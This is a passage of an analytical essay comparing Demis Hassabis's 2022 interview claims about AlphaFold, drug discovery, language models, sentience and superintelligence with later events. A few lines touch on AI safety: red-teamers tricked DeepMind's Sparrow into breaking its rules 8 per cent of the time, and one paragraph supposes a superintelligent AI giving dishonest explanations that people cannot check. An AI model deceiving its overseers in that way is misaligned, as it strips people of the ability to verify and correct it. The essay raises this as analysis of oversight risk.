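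But Go, Pong and protein folding all had a clear measure of success, which inventing a good hypothesis lacks. At Davos he pointed out that predictions in natural science may need experiments, which take time. His past successes are therefore a poor guide to how soon AI will do what he considers hardest.

It is also hard to check whether AI is "on track". Legg's prediction, as Hassabis describes it, has an end date but no milestones that AI should have reached by the sixteenth year. If the hardest problems come last, progress could appear to be on schedule until shortly before the end date and still miss it.

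## AI as a tool: science, language models and superintelligence

When Fridman asked whether an AI could earn a Nobel Prize, Hassabis compared current systems to Galileo's telescope (1:08:07–1:08:38). Galileo built the telescope and used it, so he gets the credit for what he saw. Hassabis thought the people who build and use AI should likewise get the credit, "even though these tools learn for themselves".

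He still called AI a tool in 2026. He told Manyika that for "the next decade or so" human experts would supply the hypotheses and AI would make the experts far more productive, and that AI might later become more of a collaborator. This is hard to reconcile with his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by about 2030, since AGI in his sense would come up with its own hypotheses. Perhaps he was allowing for the years scientists take to change how they work.

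### How AlphaFold works

The telescope comparison suits AlphaFold, which Hassabis explained in the interview (38:04–48:10). A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does and where a drug could attach to it. Finding one shape by experiment could take an entire PhD, so biologists had long wanted to predict it from the amino acid sequence.

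Hassabis cited Cyrus Levinthal's estimate that a protein could fold in about 10^300 ways, far too many to try one by one. At 43:01 the transcript gives this figure for an average protein of 2,000 amino acids, but Levinthal's example had 150, so either Hassabis misspoke or this is a transcription error.

AlphaFold 2 instead learned from about 150,000 structures that experimenters had worked out. That was less data than the team wanted, so they had the system predict more structures and added its highest-confidence predictions to the training set. They also built in some facts about physics and evolution, such as limits on the angles between bonds.

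The first AlphaFold predicted a table of distances between the parts of a protein, and a separate program then looked for a shape that fitted them. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape directly, so training can adjust every part of the network to reduce errors in the final shape. Hassabis said systems usually work better this way, probably because they learn the constraints better than people can specify them.

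His figures hold up fairly well against the 2021 paper by Jumper and colleagues, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*:

| Hassabis in 2022 | The 2021 paper |
|---|---|
| About 150,000 known structures | Around 100,000 unique proteins with known structures |
| A prediction takes seconds | About half a minute for 256 amino acids, two hours for 2,500 |
| Reusing its own predictions was "critical" | Reusing them improved accuracy considerably |
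| More than 30 component algorithms | 32 in the supplement |

The first two numbers differ partly because experimenters have solved many proteins more than once.

Hassabis left out an important step, in which AlphaFold 2 searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together as the protein evolves, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to make up for a change in the other. The paper reports that accuracy falls substantially when the search finds fewer than about 30 related sequences. So AlphaFold 2 doesn't really work from a single sequence alone, and it has not learned all the physics of folding.

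On 28 July 2022, four weeks after the episode, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute expanded their free database of predicted structures from about one million to more than 200 million. Hassabis had told Fridman that 500,000 researchers had used AlphaFold, which he thought was "almost every biologist in the world" (1:04:49–1:05:00). By early 2026 he put the number at over 3 million, according to Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), so his estimate of the number of biologists must have been much too low.

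Fridman predicted at 1:07:20 that work like AlphaFold would win Nobel Prizes and that the committee would give them to the humans. His prediction came true about two years later, when Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 chemistry prize. David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins.

Hassabis also described a nuclear fusion project in which a reinforcement learning system adjusted the magnetic fields of a Swiss test reactor to hold extremely hot plasma in chosen shapes (1:14:33–1:17:10). He called this problem "sort of solved", though many others remain before fusion can supply power.

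### The virtual cell

Hassabis dreamed of a virtual cell, a simulation of a living cell accurate enough to replace many laboratory experiments. He hoped for it "maybe in the next 10 years" (1:00:27), or by about 2032. He expected to build up to it by modelling how proteins interact with each other and bind to other molecules, and then whole pathways, the chains of reactions that do a particular job in a cell.

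AlphaFold 3, published in May 2024, made a good start on the first two. It predicts how proteins pair up with each other and with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Hassabis told Manyika that modelling a whole cell would need much better methods, because its reactions involve more than two molecules at a time. He suggested modelling a pathway next and then perhaps a yeast cell. He gave no date, so it is unclear whether he still had 2032 in mind.

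The remaining steps are much harder. A yeast cell contains about 42 million protein molecules that constantly move and react. AlphaFold 2 learned from a large collection of known protein structures, but nobody has a comparable record of everything that happens inside a cell.

In 2012 a team led from Stanford simulated a whole cell, a simple bacterium with 525 genes, by joining 28 models they had built by hand. Hassabis wants AI to learn the rules instead, because he thinks biology is too messy for people to write them down (1:02:09–1:03:11). Early results were discouraging. In 2025, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues reported in *Nature Methods* that seven deep learning models were no better than very simple formulas at predicting how switching genes on or off changes a cell's activity.

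A useful virtual yeast cell seems possible by 2032. A virtual human cell that drug companies could trust in place of experiments would be more surprising, unless AI greatly speeds up data collection as well as modelling.

### Drug discovery

Hassabis told Fridman that it takes roughly ten years to get from identifying a target (the molecule a drug should act on) to a drug candidate (1:00:56–1:01:13). He thought computers might cut this "by an order of magnitude", to about one year.

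Ten years is an overestimate for that stage. In the Fortune interview, Hassabis gave the same figure for the whole process from target to market-ready drug. A widely cited 2010 estimate by Paul and colleagues is about four and a half years to find a candidate and another nine for safety tests, human trials and approval. On those figures, making the first stage ten times faster would save about four years out of thirteen and a half. That would be a great achievement, but patients would still wait more than nine years.

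He later became more ambitious. In January 2025 he spoke of shortening drug discovery from a decade or more to "weeks or months", according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind's Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year*. That September he said he would like to see it take months "in the next couple of years", according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months*.

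The best evidence for a large speed-up comes from a competitor, Insilico Medicine, which says it took 18 months to get from a target to a drug candidate for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. It tested the drug, rentosertib, in 71 patients and published the results in 2025. Over twelve weeks, patients on the highest dose gained some lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost a little. The trial was small, but Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, had no drug in clinical trials in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

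Isomorphic's date for its first human trials has slipped. In January 2025 Hassabis hoped to have "some AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year". A year later he said the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). In May 2026 he said he "misspoke" in the original statement and had meant preclinical trials, the laboratory and animal tests that precede human ones, Quartz (2026) reported. Such a slip is plausible, but he corrected it sixteen months later, after the deadline had passed.

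In November 2026 he declined to give a new target. He said regulatory submissions were on track and Isomorphic would have more to announce in 2027, according to Dina (2026) in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*. The company then had more than 20 drug programmes, up from 17 early in the year. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced positive preclinical results but did not include the data. The company also did not say which drug would go into trials first or when, as MoveTheNeedle.news (2026) noted in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*. A first human trial before the end of 2026 therefore looked unlikely.

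The company's software has improved more visibly. In February 2026 it reported that its new system correctly predicted how a small molecule sits on a protein in about half of the hardest test cases, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3. This should help chemists choose which molecules to make, but it doesn't predict whether a drug will be safe or will work. Hassabis says only about 10 per cent of drugs succeed, and if AI-designed drugs fail in trials as often as others, faster discovery will mostly produce more failures.

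Hassabis told Bloomberg in November that he wanted a platform for "hundreds of drugs a year". The US regulator typically approves about 50 new drugs a year, and by that November no regulator had approved one designed by AI.

### Language models "not ready"

Hassabis was much more cautious about language models than about AlphaFold. He told Fridman that they were "not ready" to deploy at scale because researchers did not understand them well enough (1:49:29–1:50:09). He wanted better tools for analysing them, better limits on what they could do, and answers to ethical questions, such as whether an AI should always announce that it is one (he thought "probably yes"). He was very confident that researchers would develop the tools over time.

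He also objected to testing AI on the public. With a technology this powerful, he said, a mistake could do a lot of harm "before you can fix it", so he preferred careful, controlled tests to live experiments (1:51:28–1:51:57). DeepMind had followed this approach with AlphaFold by consulting 30 experts in bioethics and related fields before releasing it (1:07:05).

DeepMind's own chatbot, Sparrow, gave Hassabis reason for caution. The company had trained it to follow rules and cite evidence, and published a paper on it in September 2022. People who tried to trick Sparrow into breaking the rules succeeded 8 per cent of the time. Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind might release it to a limited group in 2023.

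After ChatGPT became very popular, Google hurried to respond and opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, less than nine months after the episode. Bard was not a DeepMind product, but Hassabis's merged team at Google DeepMind built its successor, Gemini. In February 2024 Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after it drew Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian. Users had found the problem in public, the kind of testing Hassabis had wanted to avoid, though the harm was fairly small.

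In August 2025 he told the *Guardian* that he would have preferred to keep AI in the lab for longer and do more work like AlphaFold. But a few months later he told *Fortune* that he was very proud of "getting the shipping culture going" at Google. He also praised the company's ability to put new models into its products and "immediately get great feedback from users", though he said it was still careful about what it released.

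Hassabis seems to have changed his practice more than his opinion. Researchers could not have finished in nine months all the work he had asked for, and competition from ChatGPT explains Google's decision much better. Still, there was a case for releasing the models, though he didn't discuss it in 2022. He wanted people outside the technology industry to help decide how society uses AI, and it is hard for them to contribute much if they have never used it.

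### Sentience

Fridman asked whether Hassabis had ever met a sentient language model, and he said no. He thought no existing system had "one iota" of consciousness or sentience (1:44:17–1:44:26). In his view, people who disagreed, like the Google engineer who believed LaMDA was sentient, were projecting their own minds onto these systems.

Hassabis guessed that consciousness and intelligence can each exist without the other (1:40:29–1:42:17). Dogs seem to be conscious but are not very intelligent by human standards, while a program can play Go brilliantly without seeming conscious. He therefore recommended first building AI without consciousness, as a tool, until people understood it better.

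Developers would probably struggle to follow this advice. Hassabis said that there is no agreed definition of consciousness, and that people attribute it to each other because they behave alike and have the same kind of brain (1:47:03–1:47:43). A machine can meet only the first condition, and he had just argued that language models' behaviour easily fools people. So developers who wanted to build an unconscious system would have no reliable way to check whether they had succeeded. He said his own "no" came from a "personal feeling" after using the systems every day.

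His view had changed little by April 2025, when he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that no current system felt conscious to him. He added that self-awareness was not an explicit goal but might happen implicitly. If so, a company that intended to build only tools could end up building a self-aware system.

### Superintelligence and who should control it

Hassabis told Fridman that AI might eventually be more than a tool. It could have "its own agency" and be good or bad in itself, which he treated as a separate danger from people misusing it (1:51:00–1:51:28). His comparison with Galileo's telescope would then no longer apply, because a telescope has no goals.

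Hassabis was hopeful that people could still follow what a far more intelligent system was doing. When he plays speed chess with Kasparov, he can't come up with Kasparov's moves, but he can understand them once Kasparov explains them (1:26:56–1:27:16). This works because Kasparov wants to explain and does so honestly. An AI with its own aims might not, and a person who could not have found the answer may be unable to tell whether its explanation is honest.

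Hassabis gave no probability of catastrophe and did not say how quickly AI would go from human level to superintelligence. His plan to experiment carefully depends heavily on that speed. If the change took ten years, researchers could study each new system before building the next, but they would have little chance to if it took a few weeks. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. When Fridman asked him for a probability in 2025, he declined to give a number but called the risk "non-zero" and probably not negligible.

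Fridman also asked whether controlling a superintelligent system might corrupt him (1:53:08–1:54:16). Hassabis said he tried to stay humble by keeping his old friends and learning new subjects, and that he relied on ethical colleagues. These are sensible habits, but nobody outside the company could enforce them, and they offer no protection once someone else is in charge, as Kavukcuoglu now is.

Hassabis said that as many voices as possible should help decide AI's design, values and goals (1:52:11–1:52:31). He did not expect any one person or organisation to run it, and thought it should "belong to the world" (1:57:22–1:57:36). He did not explain how this would work. Google already owned DeepMind, and the *Wall Street Journal* had reported in 2021 that DeepMind had tried for years to gain more independence and failed.

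His later proposals were more specific. In October 2023 he suggested that governments start with an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for them. In July 2026 he published an essay proposing a standards body led by the United States. Such a body is easier to set up than control by all of humanity, and many of the leading AI companies are American. But it would give most of the world less of a say than he had called for in 2022. He may have decided that a global agreement would take too long, since he had already complained to Fridman that countries could not cooperate even on climate change (1:56:22–1:56:34).

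In October 2026 he said that the wrong regulation would be worse than none. This is consistent with his essay, because he could support a standards body and still oppose a badly designed law. But companies can make the same argument against almost any bill. In 2022 he warned that AI might do a lot of harm before anyone could fix it, and if he was right, waiting for the right regulation is also dangerous.
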